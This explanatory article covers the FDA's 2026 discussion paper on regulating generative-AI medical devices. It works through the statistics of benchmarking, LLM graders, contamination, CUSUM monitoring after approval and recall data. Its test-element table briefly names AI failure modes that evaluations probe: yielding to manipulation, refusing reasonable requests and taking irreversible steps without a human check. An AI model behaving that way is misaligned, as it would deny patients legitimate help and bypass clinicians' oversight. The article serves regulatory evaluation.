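On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that describes a possible approach to regulating these devices. The paper is not draft or final guidance. The FDA states that the paper does not propose policy, set expectations about evidence, or address whether the agency would need new legal powers. According to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA does not seem to intend a separate standard of evidence for these devices, and formal policy could be months or years away.

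The FDA would judge risk on two scales. One is how independently the software acts: it may offer information, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could cause if somebody relied on it.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, gives the agency's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not lower its rating. A product for patients may rank higher than one for doctors because patients cannot check the output.

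Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how this grid relates to device classes I to III, or how much evidence each part would require.

The FDA's approach to testing before sale is based on how doctors qualify. Doctors take exams and then work under supervision, without being tested on every case they might meet. A generative device would first go through "benchmarking", a large set of tests without patients. The company would test the finished device, not just the foundation model inside it (a large general-purpose model that other companies build on). The FDA lists ten elements, and which ones apply would depend on the device's intended use and risk.

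| Group | Element | Example of what a test looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Sending too few or too many people to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within its role | Giving in to manipulation, or refusing reasonable requests |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Missed drug interactions |
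| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Wrong doses or unit conversions |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Language the patient can't follow |
| Generalisability | Consistency | Different advice when the question is reworded |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Worse answers for some dialects |
| Acting independently | Planning and using tools | Irreversible steps without a human check |

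The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) and Innolitics list five methods, which Innolitics gives in order of increasing rigour:

1. Run the device on stored inputs from real patients.
2. Run it in a working clinic but hide its outputs from everyone giving care, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
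3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its handling of real cases.
5. Run a prospective clinical study, sometimes with random assignment.

The FDA does not think every device would need the fifth. The first two suit a program that drafts radiology reports, because each scan produces one report. They suit a chatbot less well, because testing it on stored conversations or hiding its replies from patients cannot show how patients would have responded to it.

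### When one question gives many answers

Suppose a developer writes 200 questions and puts each to the device ten times, which gives 2,000 answers. These are not 2,000 independent results, because a question that confuses the device once will probably confuse it again. If the results of any two runs of the same question have a correlation of ρ, and each question gets m runs, the answers are worth about

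2,000 / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is 364. A developer who analyses the answers as 2,000 independent results will calculate a standard error that is less than half the true one. A device exactly at the required standard will then pass a nominal 2.5% test about 20% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to average the ten runs of each question and treat the 200 averages as the data. More runs help only a little, because at this correlation even unlimited runs of 200 questions provide no more information than one run each of 400 different questions. Answers to rewordings of the same question are also correlated. In a long conversation, an early misunderstanding affects every later reply, so the natural unit of analysis is the whole conversation.

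Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. One device might answer the same 90% of questions correctly on every run and always miss the rest. Another might have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly on each run. Both score 90% on average, but the second has only a 35% chance of answering a given question correctly ten times in a row. The first device's failures are also easier to find and fix.

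### How many conversations are enough

The FDA acknowledges that some of these confirmation studies may not be designed around a conventional measure of effectiveness, and it asks how companies should then choose a sample size. The right method depends on the claim being tested.

To show at the 2.5% significance level that a device gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, a company needs to test 3,688 independent conversations and find no failures. A device with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, would still fail this test about 31% of the time. If the company instead plans a test of about 5,570 conversations that allows one failure, that device would pass 89% of the time. If a clinician needs ten minutes to review each conversation, even the smaller test would take more than 600 hours to review.

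If the claim is that the device is about as good as a doctor, the sample can be smaller, but the result depends on which doctor is the comparator. The FDA mentions two possible comparators, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and a median clinician in practice. Suppose the median clinician agrees with the panel in 85% of cases. A device that also agrees in 85% matches the median clinician but fails a requirement of 90% agreement with the panel. The company would need about 800 cases for the device and another 800 for the clinicians to show, with 80% power, that the device is at most 5 percentage points worse than the median clinician. It would usually need fewer if the device and the clinicians handled the same cases.

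### Passing ten elements

The FDA has set no rule for combining the ten elements. Averaging the scores would be a bad rule, because a device that scores 96% on nine elements and 36% on recognising emergencies would still average 90%.

Suppose the company must instead pass a separate test on each element, at the 2.5% level and with 90% power. Suppose also that the tests are independent and every retry uses new cases. The table compares an adequate device with one that is adequate on nine elements but exactly at the limit on emergencies.

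| Rule | Adequate device passes | Device inadequate on emergencies passes |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass at the first attempt | 35% | 1.0% |
| Any failed element may be retried, up to three attempts each | 99% | 7.2% |
| All ten must be retaken together, up to three attempts | 72% | 2.9% |
| Any failed element may be retried, but its three attempts share the 2.5% | 92% | 2.3% |

The first rule needs no correction for the number of tests, just as requiring both sensitivity and specificity did not. But a good device's chance of passing is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Raising that to 90% would take about 73% more cases for every element.

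Unrestricted retries solve this problem but give the bad device three attempts at the emergency test, which raises its chance of passing that test from 2.5% to 1 − 0.975³ = 7.3%, before accounting for the other nine tests.

The last rule seems the best of the four. Each attempt uses a stricter level of 0.83%, and an adequate device needs only about 24% more cases on average than it would for a single attempt. The rule requires fresh cases for each attempt, because a developer who reads the failed conversations, rewrites the device's instructions and tests it on the same cases is reusing a test set. The company must also decide before testing which elements apply, or it could drop the one it failed.

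### Language models as graders

Expert time is expensive, so companies want language models to grade the answers. The FDA's paper does not rule this out, but the agency would expect any grader, whether a human expert or a language model, to be independent of both the device company and the developer of the device's underlying model.

Innolitics, which has promoted such graders since 2024, proposed that human experts audit them and accept more than 95% of their decisions. Mistakes in the remaining 5% can still decide the result if they mostly go one way. Suppose 80% of a device's answers are acceptable, and the company must show that more than 80% are. The grader accepts 99% of the acceptable answers but also 21% of the unacceptable ones, so it agrees with the experts 95% of the time. On average, it will give the device a score of 83.4%.

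With 200 answers, this device passes about 21% of the time instead of 2.5%, and with 1,000 answers, about 78%. Grading more answers makes a false approval more likely because it reduces the random error in the estimate but not the bias.

Experts can correct the score by marking a random sample of answers. If they mark 200 answers that the grading model has also marked, the company can estimate how much the model overscores on average and subtract that amount from its average score on another 5,000 answers. In this example, the corrected score is about as precise as expert marks on 590 answers. The grading model therefore saves about two thirds of the experts' work, but the company still needs experts to mark the sample.

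A grading model can share the tested model's mistakes even if a different company built it. Both may have learned the same outdated advice from the same websites, so that one repeats it and the other marks it correct. The device's maker also has to choose the grader before the test, so that it cannot try several and report the one that gives the highest scores.

### Benchmarks the model has already seen

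Foundation models learn from huge collections of text, which may include the questions and answers of public medical benchmarks, a problem researchers call contamination. It has the same effect as tuning on the test set, but it can happen without anyone at the device company looking at the test. The company may also be unable to check for it, because it doesn't know what text the model learned from.

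Suppose a device is tested on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 300 of which were in its training data. If it answers 98% of those 300 correctly and 80% of the others, it scores 85.4%, but its accuracy for new patients will be 80%. The company could write 500 new questions of the same difficulty and compare the two scores, but an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the gap only about 73% of the time.

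The FDA's paper names two other weaknesses of public benchmarks. They can become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score close to 100% and the benchmark can't distinguish them. Their questions also may not represent real use. For example, an exam question neatly lays out the relevant facts, but a frightened patient may leave out the most important one.

A set of recent questions avoids much of this if it stays private. When a company's device runs on a supplier's servers, testing it sends the supplier every question, so the company needs the supplier to agree not to keep the questions or train on them.

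### When the supplier changes the model

Many of these devices will run on a foundation model from another company, which can update it for reasons unrelated to medicine. The device company remains responsible for the finished product. The FDA asks how to detect and respond to such updates, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities.

The most direct control is a contract that keeps the device on one fixed version of the supplier's model and requires notice of any change. This works until the supplier retires that version. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes. If each test had a 2.5% false alarm rate, the device manufacturer would get about nine false alarms a year, so it would need a rule that limits false alarms across the whole series of tests.

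Once the company knows of a change, it could compare the new version with the original benchmark results, possibly under a predetermined change control plan. But if the new version had to pass all ten elements again at the first attempt, with 90% power on each, a model just as good as the old one would fail about two times in three. Companies might then delay useful updates, including safety fixes.

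The FDA also suggests a voluntary "master file". The foundation model's developer would give the agency confidential information, which device companies could cite in their applications with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a capsule maker disclosing its ingredients to the FDA but not to the drug company. The file could cover the origin of the training data, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. It would not authorise the model for any medical use.

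Such a file would help with both contamination and unannounced changes, but a developer with hundreds of millions of other users gains little from filing one. The FDA refers to a "limited incentive to disclose". Device companies would probably have to make filing a condition of buying.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS published *GenAI*, an article on the competing advice. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported in November that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

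The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is among the most detailed business comments. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, supports the two risk scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples for rating devices on them. It worries that small differences in wording could lead to very different requirements, and that companies would then design products around the boundaries. It also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it.

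The Chamber rejects the idea of general "competency" and wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. This is reasonable, because a high score on medical knowledge is weak evidence that a device calculates insulin doses correctly. But testing also needs to cover situations outside the intended tasks, such as a patient mentioning chest pain to an insulin app.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is hard to dispute for faults in the model, since a clinic can't rerun thousands of test conversations and may not know that a supplier has changed anything. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight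 that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

Patient advocates are also concerned about products outside the proposal. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. The FDA's authority depends largely on intended use, so even a demanding test for medical chatbots would not cover a general-purpose chatbot that people ask about their symptoms.

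Some of this disagreement predates the discussion paper. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*, reported that the device industry group AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes.

### What the FDA has authorised

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI. But McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that in June 2026 UpDoc announced clearance of what the company calls the first medical device software to use patient-facing large language models.

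The FDA did clear UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in a letter dated 23 December (FDA, 2025; K253281), but as a drug dose calculator. A clinician sets an insulin plan for a patient with type 2 diabetes, and the software works out each dose from that plan. Patients can report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or chat. The predicate, d-Nav, is an insulin calculator with keypad entry.

The terms "language model" and "generative AI" don't appear in the letter, the company's summary or the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. Both claims can therefore be true. The FDA has cleared a device that its maker says contains a language model, but the public records show no authorisation of generated text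 as the source of a medical decision. The FDA finds AI devices for its list mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and such a search would probably miss UpDoc's device.

The evidence was correspondingly modest. The company tested the software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but did no clinical study. The fixed algorithm limits the errors the language model can cause, and no dose adjustment can exceed 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. But the algorithm can still use a misheard number, and the public documents give no error rate for voice entry.

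UpDoc's change control plan requires data from alternative sources to match manually entered values exactly. Even 368 tests without an error would only rule out an error rate above 1% at the 2.5% level, and at a 1% error rate, a patient who reports two readings a day would have about seven wrong entries a year. The plan also requires the dosing logic to stay fixed. It does not list replacing the language model among its changes.

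Other products are further from the market. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to tools that interpret chest X-rays and write draft reports. This status offers companies closer contact with the agency during development, but it is not an authorisation.

### A pilot that lets patients use devices first

Some generative devices may reach patients before these questions are answered. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the FDA can choose not to enforce its authorisation requirement while a company collects data from real use. The device must be for use in care covered by a new Medicare payment model, alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas: early heart, kidney and metabolic disease; established heart, kidney and metabolic disease; chronic muscle and joint pain; and depression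 or anxiety.

MedTech Dive reports that the pilot's participants include Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. According to Innolitics (2026), the agent was available to Medicare patients with depression by late August 2026. The FDA does not name any participants or mention generative AI on its page about the pilot.

Companies can enter without proving effectiveness. The FDA looks for adequate safety and a reasonable expectation of benefit, and excludes devices with the potential for serious risk. How strictly it applies this exclusion matters for a therapy agent, since some people with depression will mention suicide. The agency may also decline to enforce the rules on informed consent and ethics board review.

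Participants should eventually apply for authorisation using the data they collect. A company that monitors its results as they arrive could apply just after a good month, which is the same problem as unplanned interim analyses. The FDA suggests that applicants supply performance goals, a statistical analysis plan and a timetable for submission. If the agency holds companies to all three, they will have much less room to time their applications around good results. But depression often improves with time, and data from treated patients alone cannot show how many would have recovered without the device.

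## Monitoring after approval

In a pivotal study, the null hypothesis is that the device is inadequate, and the company needs strong data to reject it. Monitoring after approval usually starts from the opposite null hypothesis, that the device still performs as it did when the regulator approved it, so showing a decline requires strong data. Monitoring can raise a false alarm about a good device, or it can detect a real decline late or not at all. If few results come in, even a bad device may not set off an alarm, so the absence of alarms can be weak evidence that the device works.

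### The CUSUM chart

A standard tool for this is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954. It updates a running score C after each patient:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + w_t)

Here w_t is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the patient's result if the device has declined divided by the probability of that result if nothing has changed. Suppose a stroke detector had 90% sensitivity at approval and a hospital wants to know if its sensitivity falls to 80%. The chart includes only patients who turn out to have a stroke. A miss is twice as likely at 80% sensitivity as at 90%, so it adds ln 2, or 0.69. A detection adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12. After rescaling and rounding, a miss adds 6 points and a detection subtracts 1. The hospital investigates if the score reaches 30.

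| Stroke patients | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | All detected | 0 |
| 9 | Missed | 6 |
| 10–13 | All detected | 2 |
| 14 | Missed | 8 |
| 15–16 | Both detected | 6 |
| 17–18 | Both missed | 18 |
| 19–21 | All detected | 15 |
| 22 | Missed | 21 |
| 23–24 | Both detected | 19 |
| 25 | Missed | 25 |
| 26 | Detected | 24 |
| 27 | Missed | 30: alarm |

The score never falls below zero, so a long period of good performance cannot build up a negative score that would delay detection of a later decline. The e-values described earlier use the same kind of likelihood ratio but have no floor. After 500 patients at 90% sensitivity, an e-value that tests for a decline would be so small that it would take about 500 more patients at 80% to reach 40.

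### False alarms against delay

The average time to false alarm is the average number of patients before an alarm if nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of patients between the start of a real decline and the alarm. The threshold determines both. The figures below assume that the score is zero when the decline begins.

| Threshold | Patients to a false alarm, sensitivity still 90% | Patients to an alarm after a fall to 80% |
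|---|---|---|
| 18 | 184 | 32 |
| 24 | 429 | 46 |
| 30 | 923 | 61 |
| 36 | 1,903 | 75 |

Each 6 points added to the threshold roughly doubles the time to a false alarm but adds only about 15 patients to the delay. A hospital with 100 stroke patients a year and a threshold of 30 would have a false alarm about once every nine years. The hospital would take about seven months to notice a fall to 80%, and by then the software would have missed about 12 strokes instead of 6. Noticing a fall to 85% would take 144 patients, or almost a year and a half.

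A CUSUM chart will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Anytime-valid tests can limit the chance of ever having one. *WATCH* (2025), which proposes a monitoring method for AI systems, notes that this guarantee can be stricter than necessary when monitoring has a fixed end date. The scheduled version of its method uses a weaker guarantee to detect real changes sooner.

These averages are hard to measure on real data because many records end before any alarm. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) uses a method from medical statistics and treats such a record like that of a patient who leaves a survival study alive.

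### Missing and late diagnoses

The chart requires confirmed diagnoses, such as which patients actually had a stroke. In breast cancer screening, confirmation may take two years, as it did in MASAI, and this wait adds to the chart's detection delay.

Doctors also tend to investigate the patients the software flags. Suppose it flags 80 of 100 patients with a disease, and only 5 of the 20 it misses are diagnosed. Its sensitivity will appear to be 80/85, or 94%, when it is really 80%. The hospital could have experts check a random sample of unflagged scans, but the sample would have to be large. If 2% of patients have the disease and the software has 90% sensitivity and 89% specificity, only about one unflagged scan in 440 is a missed case.

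A cheaper option is to monitor the software's outputs, which are available immediately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a feasibility study of this approach for imaging software. A model uses information such as the patient's age and sex to predict each scan's chance of a positive output, and CUSUM charts are set to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. For a scan with an expected 10% chance, that means a change to about 18% or 5%.

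Tracking the share of patients the software flags could detect a broken scanner connection, but it can miss a loss of accuracy. If 10% of patients have a disease and the software has 90% sensitivity and specificity, it flags 18% of them. If sensitivity falls to 80%, it still flags 17%.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Software that predicts an illness can appear to get worse because doctors act on its warnings. Suppose a sepsis alarm flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate with ordinary care. Doctors give extra treatment to 80 of the 100, including 48 of the 60, and it prevents deterioration in half of those 48. Only 36 patients then deteriorate, so the alarm seems to be right 36% of the time instead of 60%.

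The obvious remedy is to monitor only untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can work under either of two conditions, if the chart compares patients with similar predictions. An overall measure such as AUC would be misleading, because the untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk.

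One condition is that doctors choose whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded information. In the example, 12 of the 20 untreated patients would then deteriorate, which gives the correct 60%. Under the other condition, doctors can also use unrecorded information, such as how ill a patient looks, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. If only 30% of untreated patients deteriorate because doctors treat the sickest, a later fall to 20% still reflects a real 10-point change.

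Both conditions can fail as doctors learn to trust an alarm or to ignore it. Greater trust also leaves less data. If doctors treat 95 of the 100 flagged patients, only 5 untreated patients remain to monitor.

Feng and colleagues tried their CUSUM method on software that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The CUSUM chart gave an alarm for a locked version of the software during the COVID-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version stayed well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks matched how often patients had these symptoms. Companies that continually retrain their software need separate data for retraining and monitoring, because using the same data for both can invalidate the test.

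### Changes in patients and small groups

Suppose a detector finds 95% of large blockages and 70% of small ones. Its overall sensitivity is 90% when patients have four large blockages for every small one. If a hospital starts seeing patients with equal numbers of each, overall sensitivity falls to 82.5%, although the software is unchanged.

A risk-adjusted chart compares each result with what was expected for that type of patient, so it would not raise an alarm here. *WATCH* adapts to such shifts automatically. In 200 simulated runs on US medical spending data, it avoided unnecessary alarms that a standard method raised. But patients at this hospital are still getting a less sensitive test than the one the regulator approved. A hospital therefore needs an unadjusted chart to show whether performance has dropped and an adjusted one to help explain why.

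Problems that affect only a small group of patients take longer to detect. If 10 of the hospital's 100 stroke patients each year belong to a particular ethnic group, a separate chart for that group would take about six years to detect a fall to 80%. Pooling data from many hospitals shortens the wait but can hide a problem at one of them. Adding charts also increases the number of false alarms. With separate charts for groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity, scanner and site, each patient appears on five charts, and the hospital would get a false alarm about every 185 patients instead of every 923.

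An alarm is only a reason to investigate. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, a study of newborn health in a British maternity unit, recommends checking the data for errors before looking for other causes. The alarms in that study reflected a real rise in the number of babies with low health scores, to 27 in a year, ten more than expected.

### A sepsis model that did worse than reported

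Some tools perform badly from the start. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a model from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it would have triggered alerts in 18% of all stays. Differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis may explain part of the gap in AUC.

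This case involved one hospital system and a model the FDA had not reviewed, but it shows why the choice of baseline matters. Feng and colleagues' method estimates normal performance from an initial period of local data, so a model that performs poorly from the first day would look stable on the chart. Hospitals therefore also need to compare local results with the company's published figures.

### What recalls show

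*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls between them, counting a recall once for each device it covered. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, and 59% were still unresolved when the study ended.

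Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly, but did not test this.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between recalls and missing evidence. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and combined US adverse event reports with safety notices from 18 European countries. Forty-three devices were recalled, at a median of 458 days after authorisation.

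| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information on clinical studies | 180 | 7.2% |
| Standalone software | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The difference shrank after adjustment for other characteristics. For a typical radiology device that combined software and hardware and had no safety reports, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which adds parts that can fail, so part of their stronger result may reflect the type of product.

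The two studies also cover largely the same devices, so they do not independently confirm each other. *PROACTIVE-AI* is not independent either, because it trained a model on Lee and colleagues' data. It found that the number of patients in clinical trials was the strongest predictor of recall.

Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching adverse event report or safety notice in either source, so existing reporting systems often gave no public warning. Recalls also rarely catch a gradual loss of accuracy, as explained in the section on bio-creep.

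### What the FDA has asked about monitoring

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools. They want monitoring to use formal hypothesis tests, one for changes in the data and another for changes in performance.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It acknowledges that companies evaluate many devices mainly with stored data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It also asks which measures and data sources people use, what should trigger further evaluation, and how people respond when performance falls. The request proposes no policy, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

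MedTech Dive reports that the agency received more than 100 comments. The industry group AdvaMed said existing quality rules were enough. The American Hospital Association wanted risk-based monitoring requirements for manufacturers because some hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to monitor the products themselves. Patients asked for openness about updates and for measures of harms such as extra appointments and delayed care.

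A locked model can lose accuracy when patients or equipment change. The nausea software that set off an alarm during the pandemic was locked. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association's argument that locked models may not need monitoring is therefore hard to accept.

No monitoring rule has followed. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed no guidance specifically on the real-world performance of AI, and put the final version of the general AI device guidance on its lower-priority list. The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI returned to the subject of monitoring.

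### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

In that paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device if the company monitors it more closely after sale. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible forms of monitoring: repeating the benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for drift. The FDA also asks how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

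Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, argues that a study before sale measures one version in one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring covers the versions and patients that matter and can find failures nobody predicted. This argument is strongest for rare errors, such as dangerous advice from a chatbot. Testing for these takes thousands of conversations. A popular product might have that many in a single day, although someone would still have to review them.

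The main objection is that patients bear the risk in the meantime. Suppose 50 hospitals, each with 100 stroke patients a year, use a detector with a true sensitivity of 80% instead of the expected 90%. If they pooled their results and knew every diagnosis immediately, a CUSUM chart would raise an alarm in less than a week on average. But if the detector stayed in use for 458 days, the median time to recall in Ren and colleagues' study, it would miss about 630 more strokes than expected. A faster alarm would hardly reduce that number unless someone acted on it.

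Accepting weaker evidence before approval in exchange for monitoring afterwards also weakens the monitoring. A control chart needs a baseline, so if the FDA authorises a device without knowing its sensitivity well, a test of whether it "still performs as approved" has no clear meaning.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The FDA's accelerated approval of drugs, which began in 1992, similarly relies in part on evidence collected after approval. A drug for a serious disease can go on sale because it improves an indirect measure, such as tumour size, but the company must then confirm that patients benefit. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that 104 of 278 such approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of the 104, at least one trial was past its original completion date.

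*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life for only 20, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Of the rest, 10 had been withdrawn and 7 were unresolved.

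Withdrawal can take years even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

Rathi and colleagues (2015) examined 28 high-risk devices approved in 2010 and 2011. The FDA had required 33 post-approval studies of these devices, and companies had completed 6 of them three to five years after approval. Some of the unfinished studies needed long follow-up, so they were not necessarily late.

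Neither record comes from AI software, which a company could switch off or restore to an earlier version within hours. But the company loses revenue if it does so. The FDA's power to require follow-up studies is also narrower for 510(k) devices than for those with premarket approval. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, says that the proposed controls after sale may need new legal authority. The FDA's device centre said in earlier guidance that later data could sometimes fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this. The idea could still spread one device at a time. According to Covington, the FDA authorised the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly provided for them.

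A better version of the trade would put the burden of proof back on the company, so that the null hypothesis is again that the device is inadequate. Time-limited clearances, which Lee and colleagues suggest, would do this by lapsing unless the company supplies confirmatory data. The 50 hospitals would see the roughly 470 patients needed to test the 85% detector in the first section in about five weeks, so a one-year clearance would leave ample time. For a rare disease, the same test could take many years, and patients would be using an unproven device throughout.
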